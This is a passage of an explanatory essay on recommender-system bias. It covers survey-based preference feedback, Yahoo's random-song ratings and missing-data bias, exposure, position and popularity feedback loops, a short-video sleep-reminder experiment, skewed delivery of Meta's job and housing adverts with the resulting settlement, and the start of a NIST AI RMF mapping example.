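| Share of feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |
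| Usability score, out of 100 | 84.1 | 83.2 |

One change among seven people would produce an average of 0.14. Some participants without prompts forgot that the system existed. The difference is large for such a small trial, and the usability scores suggest that people didn't find the questions a nuisance. The wanted videos also took up a larger share of watch time than of the feed, which is encouraging because users could have skipped the videos that Compass inserted. But ten days is too short to tell whether users would eventually start ignoring the prompts, and a system that suggests preferences may influence the wishes it is meant to discover.

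### Who answers, and how long the answer lasts

Only 3% of people answered Videoland's survey and 4.5% answered Spotify's. Bénédict and colleagues cite 2% for Google surveys about individual items. Making feedback easier can help. Mozilla's volunteers gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos with the one-click button and 37 with only YouTube's own controls. This difference was statistically significant only after the researchers left out the people who gave the most feedback, so its size is uncertain.

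Spotify is so large that even a low response rate produced answers from 116,000 people. The more serious problem is that those people may differ from everyone else. Videoland users bookmarked an average of 0.03 items per session, but those who reached the survey's question about intent bookmarked 0.09. People who keep a watchlist may be more willing to answer surveys. Or the survey may have changed their behaviour by introducing them to the watchlist, which two of the possible answers mentioned.

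Companies can correct for some of this skew by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. To do so, they need to know who saw the survey and ignored it, which Bénédict and colleagues did not know. Weighting also can't correct for differences that the data doesn't record, such as being in a hurry. A model trained on survey answers, like YouTube's, will carry any remaining skew into its predictions for people who never answered.

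Requests also go out of date. YouTube deletes a custom feed's prompt after 30 days without use, and a Dear Algo request lasts seven days. No single period suits every request. Someone who asks for more NBA news during the play-offs may be tired of it a month later, while someone who asks not to see diet videos might want that to last for years. Asking again would solve the problem but add to the effort that already puts most people off.

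Short lifetimes do have the advantage of limiting how much a service knows about its users. Someone who asks for fewer posts about drinking reveals directly what might only be guessed at from their clicks. Wang and colleagues warn that stored intentions, including inferred ones, may reveal sensitive interests, and they call for expiry, deletion and access limits. Some Dear Algo requests are public posts, which other people can repost to apply them to their own feeds. YouTube keeps custom feeds private, but adds the videos people watch there to their ordinary watch history, which may influence their main recommendations. Someone who asks for videos about grief during a bad month may therefore keep getting them after the prompt expires.

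## Yahoo's random-song survey: distortions in the data

In 2006, Yahoo collected ratings of songs that people had not chosen, and researchers were still using the data nearly two decades later. Researchers need such ratings to find out whether the songs people choose to rate differ from those they leave unrated. People who answer a survey may also differ from people who ignore it.

### Ten songs at random

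In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (2012), Marlin, Zemel and colleagues describe the study, which they ran on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. Listeners could rate each song from one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what the station played next. In the United States, 35,786 users clicked a link in the player and took part over three weeks in August and September 2006. They answered sixteen questions and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000. Participants could play a 30-second clip of each song before rating it.

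The main analysis covers 5,400 participants who already had at least ten ratings on record. The researchers could therefore compare these people's ratings of songs they had chosen to rate with their ratings of random songs from the same pool. Ratings of four and five stars were many times rarer for the random songs.

Yahoo later released data from the study. According to *Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering* (2012), the release contains 311,704 ratings by 15,400 users of songs they chose themselves, and 54,000 ratings of random songs. Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, compared the two sets for 2,361 people who appear in both. For the self-chosen songs, one star is the most common rating and five stars the next. For the random songs, ratings become less common with each additional star.

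The two peaks fit what participants said about their habits. In the survey, 94% said they "very often" rated a song they loved when they heard it, and 78% said the same of songs they hated, but only 37% said so of songs they felt neutral about. Almost two-thirds said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it, so the ratings are subject to selection bias.

The gap between the survey and radio ratings might instead exist because people rated more harshly in the survey. The researchers checked about 1,700 cases in which someone had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well. They still warn that the gap is not conclusive evidence by itself. In principle, the ratings already on record might explain which other songs people went on to rate, and a good enough model could then allow for the gap without a survey. But the researchers find the evidence compelling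 when combined with what people said about their rating habits.

Marlin and colleagues also used 400 participants to estimate how likely a song was to have a rating on record, depending on how many stars the listener would give it. The table applies their estimates to an invented listener's opinions of 1,000 songs.

| Stars the listener would give | Songs (invented) | Chance of a rating on record (estimated) | Ratings on record |
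|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1.4% | 8.4 |
| 2 | 170 | 1.1% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 130 | 2.7% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 70 | 6.3% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 30 | 22.5% | 6.8 |

The listener would give the 1,000 songs an average of 1.8 stars, but the 25 or so recorded ratings average 3.0. Their distribution also has the two peaks that Archimbaud and colleagues found in the real data.

Most people said they very often rated songs they hated, yet a song someone hates has only an estimated 1.4% chance of a rating. Both can be true because listeners have to hear a song before rating it, and the station tended to play songs that suited them. The estimates therefore combine selection bias with exposure bias, and the survey data aren't enough to separate the two.

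### What the missing ratings do to a model

To measure the effect of the distortion, the researchers trained a model on about 218,000 ratings of songs that users had chosen themselves and used it to predict 50,000 ratings of random songs. At its best, the model was wrong by an average of 1.21 stars. A version that accounted for the estimated chances was wrong by an average of 0.71 stars, about 40% less.

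The ordinary model also got slightly worse at predicting ratings of the random songs as the researchers made it more complex, even though it fitted the self-chosen ratings better. A company that tested the model only on self-chosen ratings, as was standard, could have mistaken the added complexity for an improvement, because the test data had the same gaps as the training data.

The improved version depended on having some random ratings. When the model had to learn the chances itself, with the estimates only as a starting point, it still beat the ordinary model but did not come close to 0.71. It tended to treat almost all the missing ratings as two stars. But the researchers needed only 400 people's answers to improve predictions for thousands of others, so a company might not have to bother many customers.

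The survey also involved some selection. Participants volunteered, and the main analysis covered only people who already rated songs. The song pool was limited to songs with at least 500 ratings. The results may therefore not hold for obscure music or for listeners who never rate anything.

### Unseen, well placed, popular or praised

Most recommenders now learn from clicks and viewing rather than stars. Exposure bias is a bigger problem with this kind of data, because a click is some evidence of interest but the lack of one may mean nothing. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference for Recommendation*, express this as a product:

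recorded response = exposure × relevance

Each quantity is 0 or 1. Exposure is 1 if the person saw the item, and relevance is 1 if the item suits that person. A recorded 0 can therefore mean that the person saw the item and didn't want it, or never saw it.

Suppose a service has 1,000 users and shows a jazz recording to 100 of them, of whom 20 click. The log has no click from the other 980, but only 80 of them saw the recording and declined it. A model that treats all 980 as refusals will estimate interest at 2%, although 20% of those who saw the recording clicked. The 20% is a fair estimate for all users only if the service picked the 100 at random. If an earlier model picked them because they liked jazz, the figure is probably too high. Showing some items to randomly chosen users reveals both errors.

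Exposure bias has causes besides the earlier recommender. Chen and colleagues point out that people also come across items through searches, friends and the places where they live. With this kind of bias, the model's estimate of the user's tastes is wrong. Mansoury (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems*, also uses the term for recommendations that show some items or suppliers too much and others too little, which may be unfair to musicians.

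Position bias is the advantage items get from being near the top of a list. People may not look any further, or they may trust the service to have put the best item first.

Swapping two songs' positions for a random half of users shows how large the effect of position is. Suppose 12% of users click on song A in first place and 6% click on song B in second, which makes A look twice as appealing. With the order swapped, 8% click on B in first place and 9% click on A in second. In either position, A gets one and a half times as many clicks as B, so people do prefer it, but by less than the original order suggested.

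Popularity bias occurs when a recommender suggests popular items more often than their popularity justifies. For example, a song with 10% of all plays might get 25% of all recommendations. A model trained mostly on data about hits tends to score them too highly for everyone, so its recommendations reflect the majority's taste rather than the individual user's. This hurts people with unusual tastes most. A company can detect the bias by comparing each item's share of recommendations with its share of past plays.

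*Candidate Set Sampling for Evaluating Top-N Recommendation* (2023) measures how unevenly ratings are spread over the songs in Yahoo's data. It uses the Gini index, which is 0 if every song has the same number of ratings and approaches 1 if a few songs have nearly all of them. The index is 0.56 for the self-chosen ratings and 0.08 for the random ones. The random set is even by design, so the difference shows only that people's attention was concentrated on some songs. It doesn't show whether those songs deserved to be popular, but the random ratings can help answer that. If the songs with the most self-chosen ratings scored no higher than the rest when people got them at random, their popularity would have little to do with their quality.

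Conformity bias affects the opinion people give, because they go along with others against their own judgement. A viewer who would have given a film two stars might see that its average is 4.6 and give it four so as not to seem harsh. The model is then trained on a rating that reflects other people's opinion rather than the viewer's. Chen and colleagues cite research in which ratings followed a different pattern once people had seen public opinion. A company could look for the effect by hiding the average from a random group of users until they have rated the film.

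Choosing items at random doesn't remove conformity bias, because people can still know what others think of an item they didn't choose. Yahoo's survey showed the artist's name with every song, so a famous name may have influenced ratings even of randomly chosen songs.

### How a small lead grows

These distortions can grow when a service retrains its model on the results of its own recommendations. Suppose two videos, A and B, are equally good, and each is clicked by 10% of the people who see it. The service has 1,000 places to fill in each round, and in the first it happens to give 550 to A and 450 to B. After each round, it retrains on the clicks and divides the next 1,000 places in proportion to the square of each video's clicks, a simple way to represent a ranking that favours whichever item is ahead.

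A's share of the next round = (A's clicks)² ÷ ((A's clicks)² + (B's clicks)²)

| Round | Places for A | Places for B | Clicks on A | Clicks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 450 | 55 | 45 |
| 2 | 599 | 401 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 691 | 309 | 69 | 31 |

In the fourth round, A would get 833 places. By then the log would contain 184 clicks on A and 116 on B, which would look like good evidence that people prefer A, although nobody does.

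Whether A's lead grows depends on how the service allocates places. If it allocated them in proportion to clicks, A would keep its 550 places indefinitely, so its lead would neither grow nor shrink. If it divided each video's clicks by the number of times it had shown the video, it would get 10% for both and see at once that they were equal.

That last remedy requires the service to record what it showed as well as what people clicked on. It also fails if A usually appeared higher up the page, and it can't produce an estimate for a video that nobody has seen. In simulations reviewed by Chen and colleagues, loops of this kind made popular items more popular and unpopular ones less so. Conformity can produce a similar loop without a recommender, since each person who follows the majority makes it look larger to the next person.

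### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

In 2022 one of China's largest short-video platforms ran an experiment to get people to go to bed. The experiment shows how long the effects of a small change to a feed can last. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) explain in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that 28 celebrities recorded videos, mostly under thirty seconds, telling viewers in a friendly way that it was late and time to sleep.

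The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group and raised the reminders' ranking scores for that group between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. The increase stopped for each person once a reminder appeared in their feed, so it gave nobody more than one extra reminder. An average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

The researchers analysed 100,000 people each from the treatment and control groups. A reminder reached 18.5% of the treatment sample and 2.3% of the control sample.

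| Difference between treatment and control groups | Campaign week | Later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the app, 1 a.m. to 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% for eight weeks |
| Total time on the app | +2.18% | about +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no clear difference |

These figures cover the whole treatment group, most of whom never got a reminder. Among people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93%. That percentage is probably too high, because it compares their increase with the average late-night use of all users. About a third of the sample never opened the app during those hours, so the people who saw reminders must have started above that average.

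The increase itself is hard to dismiss. The two groups were alike beforehand, and people who never used the app late at night showed no effect. Live-stream viewing, which the campaign's ranking change did not cover, showed no effect either.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrity videos, so it showed them too few and got too little evidence to correct its estimate. This is self-reinforcing exposure bias. The campaign broke the cycle by putting a celebrity in the feed. People responded, the system updated its estimate, and their feeds stayed different after the campaign ended.

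They have several pieces of evidence for this. The effect outlasted the campaign, which would be surprising if people had only been reacting to a novelty. The mix of videos also changed, and the categories that gained most tended to be ones already in the feeds of celebrity-video fans, such as games and anime. People became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, whether or not the category had much to do with celebrities. If the reminders had worked as adverts for celebrity content, the improvement should have been concentrated in related categories.

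Finally, the share of celebrity videos in people's feeds rose most among those who had previously seen a moderate number of them. Luo and colleagues expected this because the system would have had some evidence of these people's interest, but not conclusive evidence.

The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that viewing increased. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity videos made up about 2.04% of recommendations in the treatment group and 2.03% in the control group. The difference was much larger for games, at about 4.07% compared with 3.92%, which is odd if the system had detected more interest in celebrities. The differences between people with high, moderate and low previous exposure were also too small to rule out chance.

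Another possible explanation is that people formed a habit of staying up later, which could have lasted for weeks. The platform's ranking takes the time of day into account, so that habit alone might have got them more games and anime. Luo and colleagues reply that habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns rather than change them, but a habit of watching at a different hour might do both. They also acknowledge that they can't fully rule out that the reminders made people fonder of the platform in general. The platform could test whether the system's learning caused the lasting effect by repeating the campaign and keeping the responses of a random half of the treatment group out of the training data. If the learning was the cause, that half should return to normal much sooner.

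Even if Luo and colleagues are right, "under-supplied" means only that people watched more when they got more. They describe the result as a better match between videos and viewers, yet the extra viewing was largely in the hours when the platform was telling people to sleep. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, longer sessions can come from videos that are more worthwhile or merely harder to stop watching, and viewers in the experiment were not asked which it was. The recommender may therefore have corrected a real gap in its data and still misread what people wanted at that hour.

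A team that stopped measuring when the campaign ended would have seen the increase but not how long it lasted. The treatment group's responses may also have affected the control group, because the platform trains its models on everyone's behaviour. If they changed the control group's feeds in the same direction, the true effect was larger than the measured one.

### Correcting the loop

The most straightforward remedy is to show some people items at random and learn from their responses, as Yahoo did. Chen and colleagues describe this as effective, but with the drawback that random items are mostly worse than the ones the service would have chosen. Services can also choose more carefully which uncertain items to try, or correct the data they already have. Propensity weighting, for instance, gives more weight to responses to items the system was unlikely to show.

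Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, looked for evidence that such corrections keep working once a system retrains on its own results. They screened 347 papers and kept those that had tested a correction over several rounds of retraining or on live users. Only 24 qualified, and two of those were not about recommenders.

| How the researchers tested the correction | Studies |
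|---|---|
| Simulation only | 14 |
| Live A/B test only | 7 |
| Both | 3 |

Stoecker and colleagues cite an earlier survey of research on popularity bias, in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods on fixed data without updating the model. Such a test can show that a correction works once, but not what happens when people respond to the corrected recommendations and the system learns from those responses. In some simulations, corrections that worked at first failed in the long run.

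The live tests have a different weakness. Seven of the ten studies that included a live test reported only measures of performance, such as how often people clicked. A company needs to know whether a correction reduces clicks, but a rise in clicks doesn't mean the distortion has shrunk. In the example of the two videos, total clicks stay at 100 in every round however unfairly the service treats B, so a team watching that total couldn't detect the problem or the benefit of fixing it.

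Companies may have run other live tests without publishing them, and Stoecker and colleagues searched only a few databases. Researchers outside the companies mostly have to rely on simulations, and no simulator is used widely enough to make their results easy to compare. These researchers also have to assume how people respond to recommendations. If they base those assumptions on ordinary logs, they may build the logs' distortions into their simulations.

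## Meta's job and housing adverts: different treatment of groups

Recommendation algorithms also help choose which adverts people see. When Facebook or Instagram has space to show someone an advert, Meta runs an instant auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The winner depends partly on a prediction of what the person will do. US law prohibits discrimination in adverts for housing, jobs and credit, so a skew in who sees these adverts may be illegal, while a similar skew in a music feed might only be an annoyance.

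### How the auction chooses an audience

An advertiser chooses a target audience and a budget, and Meta decides which members of that audience see the advert. The advert with the highest total value wins the space. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula as

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

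The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. Meta usually sets the bid as well, within the advertiser's budget.

Suppose a forestry company bids $2 per click on a job advert, and the best rival advert has a total value of 3 cents. If the model predicts that men will click 2% of the time and women 0.5%, then, ignoring the quality score, the forestry advert is worth 4 cents when the viewer is a man and 1 cent when the viewer is a woman. It beats the rival only when the viewer is a man, so every man sees it and no woman does, even though the women's average interest is a quarter of the men's.

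A woman who has felled trees for ten years would miss the advert too, unless the model had some record of her experience. Otherwise, it would use the average for people like her in place of her own intent. She can't correct the mistake by clicking on an advert she never sees, so it persists because of exposure bias. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, call this a negative inference. They point out that Facebook users could remove some of the interests the company had inferred, but could not control its guesses about what did not interest them.

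### Identical targeting, different audiences

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that housing advertisers on Facebook could exclude people by "ethnic affinity". Ali and colleagues tested whether audiences would still be skewed if the advertiser excluded nobody. They spent more than $8,500 on sets of adverts. The adverts in each set ran at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, and differed only in content. Competition from other advertisers and the mix of people online therefore affected every advert in a set equally.

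Facebook told advertisers the sex of the people they reached, but not their race. To infer race, the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records, which list it. They uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so that Facebook's report of where people saw an advert also indicated their race. They could not classify the roughly 10% of views that came from outside these areas.

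An advert for bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men, and an advert for cosmetics reached one that was over 90% women. Most of this difference came from the pictures. When the researchers swapped them after about six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

This suggested that Facebook was classifying the pictures automatically. To test this, the researchers made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square but software could still read the image. Among all US users, the invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects reached audiences that were about 60% men, while those of stereotypically female subjects reached audiences that were about 45% men. Viewers could not have been responding to the pictures, so the difference must have come from Facebook's predictions.

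The researchers then advertised eleven kinds of job, using five different pictures for each and linking to real listings. These were the most extreme results:

| Advert | Audience reached |
|---|---|
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% women |
| Taxi driver | 75% Black |

Housing adverts showed little skew by sex but a clear one by race. The estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses to buy. The researchers ran each advert twice, swapping which areas supplied the white and Black voters, in case people in different places wanted different homes. The gap between the housing adverts shows that content affected who saw them. However, the 27% doesn't mean that Facebook was steering luxury rentals towards Black users, because a plain advert linking to Google reached a similar, mostly Black audience.

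These were the researchers' own adverts, so the percentages may not hold for every lumber company. The results also don't show whether Facebook was selecting people with relevant experience. If more men than women in the audience had worked in forestry, a system that selected experienced workers would reach more men.

### Jobs that need the same skills

US employment law lets advertisers prefer people with qualifications that a job genuinely requires, and a platform might use this to defend showing job adverts to some groups more than others. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes a test designed to rule out this defence, which used adverts for pairs of jobs that need similar skills but are at companies or in industries with different proportions of women.

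| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

Suppose 55% of the qualified drivers in an audience are men. A system that selected only for qualifications would show the Domino's and Instacart driving adverts to groups that were each about 55% men. If the Domino's group were 65% men and the Instacart group 50%, differences in driving experience couldn't explain the gap, because they would affect both adverts equally.

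The researchers ran each pair on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, three times on each site with different audiences. They tested whether the gap was larger than chance would explain with

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the shares of women among the views of the two adverts, s is the share for both together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of views. A gap counts as significant if z is above 1.96 in either direction.

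On Facebook, all nine trials showed a significant gap, and in each case the advert for the employer with more women reached relatively more women. For the sales jobs, z was 11 or more. On LinkedIn, eight trials showed no significant gap. The ninth showed a gap just over the threshold, in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected. Even without skew, nine trials would produce at least one significant gap about 37% of the time.

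LinkedIn's result is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that delivery there was even. In one trial, women made up 54.5% of 426 views of the Instacart advert and 49.2% of 474 views of the Domino's one. This 5.3-point gap was not statistically significant (z = 1.59), but with so few views, no gap under about 6.5 points would have been. The researchers also had to infer sex from location on LinkedIn, and couldn't do so for 31% to 44% of the views they broke down.

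The researchers had asked both sites to find people likely to apply or click. When they asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank, but a gap still appeared in at least two of the three trials for each job. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore explains only part of the skew.

### Two measures of a gap

Whether an advert treats groups unequally depends partly on whom the comparison includes. The simpler measure of group disparity covers everyone in the audience:

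difference in exposure = share of men shown the advert − share of women shown it

The other covers only people who are qualified for what the advert offers, or interested in it:

difference among the qualified = share of qualified men shown it − share of qualified women shown it

Computer scientists call a difference of zero on the first measure "demographic parity" and a difference of zero on the second "equal opportunity". Suppose an employer advertises for an electrician to an audience of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 200 of the men and 50 of the women are qualified.

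| | All men shown it | All women shown it | Qualified men shown it | Qualified women shown it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 (10%) | 25 (2.5%) | 100 (50%) | 25 (50%) |
| System B | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 100 (50%) | 10 (20%) |

System A has a gap of 7.5 percentage points in exposure between men and women, but no gap among qualified people. System B has no gap in overall exposure, but qualified men are two and a half times as likely as qualified women to see the advert, because most of the women it shows the advert to can't take the job. A company that checked only overall exposure would prefer system B.

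The second measure seems better suited to skilled jobs, but it needs a fair way to decide who counts. If "interested" means having clicked on similar adverts, people who never saw those adverts will count as uninterested, and the measure will have the same bias it is meant to detect. Overall exposure is easier to defend for housing, because few housing adverts require any qualification.

### Whether the predictions are right

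Pairing the jobs rules out differences in qualifications as an explanation, but not differences in how people respond to the adverts. Women may be more likely to click on an advert for a job at a jewellery shop than for one at a car dealership. If so, showing them the jewellery advert gets the employer more applicants for its money and spares people adverts they would ignore. Hardly anyone objects when the same method shows country music mainly to white users and hip-hop mainly to Black users, as it did in Ali and colleagues' tests.

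The invisible pictures partly answer this defence, because they show that the skew can begin before anyone has responded to an advert. Facebook's model may still have learned real differences from responses to earlier adverts. Adverts also don't always go to the group more likely to respond. Ali and colleagues cite an experiment by Lambrecht and Tucker in which adverts for careers in science and technology reached more men, although women clicked on them at a higher rate. One explanation is that other advertisers pay more to reach women, so a campaign with a small budget loses the auctions for them. Ali and colleagues found support for this when they ran one advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest.

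The strongest reply is that even if the averages are accurate, they reveal little about the woman with ten years in forestry, and a wrong guess does much more harm when recommending jobs than albums. She also has no way of knowing what she missed. People can buy a newspaper aimed at others to see its job adverts, but they can't easily look at another person's Facebook feed.

As a remedy, *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) urges platforms to act on what users say they want from adverts for economic opportunities, instead of on the platform's judgement of relevance. If a woman said she was looking for forestry work, whether she saw adverts for it would then no longer depend on how often other women had clicked on them. But people would be unlikely to ask for a kind of job they didn't know was open to them, so delivery would still need to be checked.

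### The settlement

The US government sued Meta in June 2022, in the Justice Department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* (2022), the complaint alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics. The government also objected to Meta's targeting options and to a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers.

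The two sides settled the same day, and the court approved the agreement on 27 June. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the act allowed, and agreed to stop using the lookalike tool for housing adverts. It also had to build a system to make the audience that saw a housing advert more closely match the audience eligible to see it. Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who had brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that eliminating algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will" rather than feasibility.

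Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. Its engineers explain how it works in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023):

1. The advertiser labels an advert as housing, which switches the system on.
2. Meta identifies the eligible audience, meaning people who fit the advertiser's targeting and have seen any advert on Meta in the past 30 days. It calculates each group's share of all the adverts these people saw in that time.
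3. As the advert runs, Meta counts how many of its views go to each group. It takes sex from people's profiles, estimates race from surname and postcode, and adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy.
4. Meta compares the two sets of shares to find which groups are seeing the advert too little or too much.
5. Before each auction, one model votes on whether raising the bid would reduce the gap by sex, and another does the same for race. They receive a list of numbers summarising the person's behaviour, but not the person's sex or race. If both vote yes, the system raises the bid. Otherwise it leaves the bid alone or, in the stronger version, lowers it.
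6. The auction goes ahead with the new bid, and the resulting views update the counts.

The gap in step 4 is what Meta calls variance, which is not the variance of ordinary statistics:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's share of eligible views − group's share of this advert's views|

Suppose Black users account for 20% of eligible views but 30% of an advert's views. Hispanic users account for 20% of both, white users for 50% and 42%, and other users for 10% and 8%. The differences are 10, 0, 8 and 2 percentage points. The variance is half the sum of these differences, or 10%, which means Meta would have to move one in ten of the advert's views to another group to close the gap.

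Timmaraju and colleagues say this can count as either demographic parity or equal opportunity, depending on whether one regards everyone the advertiser targeted as qualified. Treating them all as qualified is a generous reading of equal opportunity for jobs, since an advertiser can target a whole state for a software job without assuming that everyone there can write software.

In a two-week A/B test, the stronger version reduced the share of adverts with a variance above 10% by 76% for sex and 54% for race. The version that could only raise bids reduced it by 54% for sex and 30% for race.

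The settlement set the minimum percentage of housing adverts that had to stay within each limit over a four-month period.

| Limit on variance | Adverts with at least 300 views | Adverts with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Nearly one in five of the larger adverts could therefore exceed a 10% variance by race without breaking the agreement. Meta had until the end of 2023 to reach the 10% targets for these adverts.

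Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) reported that Guidehouse had verified that the system met the agreed standards. But Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies, runs no test adverts and sees no costs. It can check Meta's arithmetic but has little means of checking the underlying counts.

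### Testing the remedy from outside

For their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues bought pairs of identical adverts for products such as hair care, golf, insurance and university courses. They labelled one advert in each pair as housing to switch the system on. None of the adverts was really for housing, so leaving the second advert in each pair unlabelled broke no rule.

All 18 pairs that measured race had a variance above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. For sex, the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases. The researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline by averaging the audiences of the adverts with the system on, so those adverts were bound to look close to it. But the audiences also changed. The audience for one hair-product advert was 60% to 65% Black without the system and 43% to 44% Black with it.

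The system made delivery fairer, but on average it also reduced the number of people an advert reached by 9.82% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product advert, both groups saw it less. Philosophers and computer scientists call this levelling down, because it closes a gap without making anyone better off.

Part of the problem is that variance is measured in views under the settlement, so an advert shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero. Every advert also counts equally, however many people see it. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all views. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 81% target while leaving most views uncorrected, though Imana and colleagues do not show that it did so.

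They also tried a simpler method, dividing a $20 budget equally between four campaigns for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. It reached more people in all four groups than Meta's system did for the same money. Meta would have to do this on behalf of housing advertisers, because the settlement bars it from offering them targeting by protected characteristics. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) argues that if Meta's system achieves its goal, the end effect is no different from using those characteristics directly, even though the simpler method might look like the explicit use of race and sex that the law is meant to prevent.

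### Job adverts and the law since the settlement

The settlement covers only housing adverts. Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit adverts in the United States, but it is not legally required to meet the same targets for them. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product advert as a job or credit advert, 55% to 60% of the users it reached were still Black, and its variance stayed above 10%. They tested only one advert on three audiences, but the results were much closer to those without any correction than to those for housing.

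Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* (2023). The department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, which revised the last one in December 2024. Unless the parties extended the agreement, court oversight of the system ended in June 2026, although the Fair Housing Act still applies.

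The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that Meta discriminates by sex when it shows people job adverts. The Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann pursued the case, and its lawyer Berty Bannor discussed the decision in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). The case drew on tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which paid to run real vacancies from the job site Indeed on Facebook, with gender-neutral pictures and wording. Global Witness found that Facebook showed the adverts selectively by sex. The neutral wording makes it harder to blame the advertiser for the skew.

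### Measuring what nobody recorded

A company that doesn't record sex or race can't calculate either measure of disparity, and it may not see any sign of a problem in its ordinary figures. In the forestry example, the click rate would be a healthy 2%, and the log would contain no record of women ignoring the advert because no women saw it.

As with Netflix's thumbnails, a model's predictions can reflect race even when its data doesn't include it. Meta's correction depends on this, since the models that adjust the bids can shift an advert's audience by race without ever receiving a person's race.

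A company that hasn't recorded people's race can estimate it, but errors in the estimates tend to make gaps look smaller. Suppose the eligible audience for an advert is half Black and half white, but 70% of the people who see it are Black. If the company guesses race correctly 80% of the time for both groups, it will count 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of viewers as Black. Its estimate for the eligible audience will still be 50%, so a gap of 20 percentage points will look like one of 12.

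Asking people for their race would give better figures, but many might reasonably not want an advertising company to have that information. Meta instead estimates race for batches of views and adds noise, to try to measure the gap without keeping a label on each person. The noise matters most for adverts with few views, where a small error in the count can change a group's share considerably.

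## The NIST Map function applied to a video recommender

The click rate on the forestry advert did not show that women were missing, so someone would have to suspect the problem before anyone could check for it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this stage mapping.

Map is one of four functions in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations of any size that build or use AI systems. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers context and possible harms, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers how the organisation responds to the results. According to NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), most organisations would set up Govern first and then start with Map. Each function consists of numbered outcomes, such as Map 1.1, which NIST stresses are not a checklist. NIST's online Playbook suggests ways to achieve these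 outcomes, and its *Map* section covers the ones for mapping.

Suppose a video service has two million users and carries guitar lessons, recipes, comedy and documentaries. It orders its home page by the chance of a click, and viewers complain about misleading thumbnails. A product team proposes to rank by predicted watch time instead, much as YouTube did in 2012:

score = probability of a click × expected minutes watched after a click

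The service is invented, and so are the entries in its map.

### What people come for

Under Map 1, the team records the context: what the system is for, who will use it and where, what those people expect, and what the team assumes about them. The team first states the purpose, "to help signed-in adults find a video that is worth their time", and then lists the people who depend on the home page.

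| Who | What they expect | What the team has assumed |
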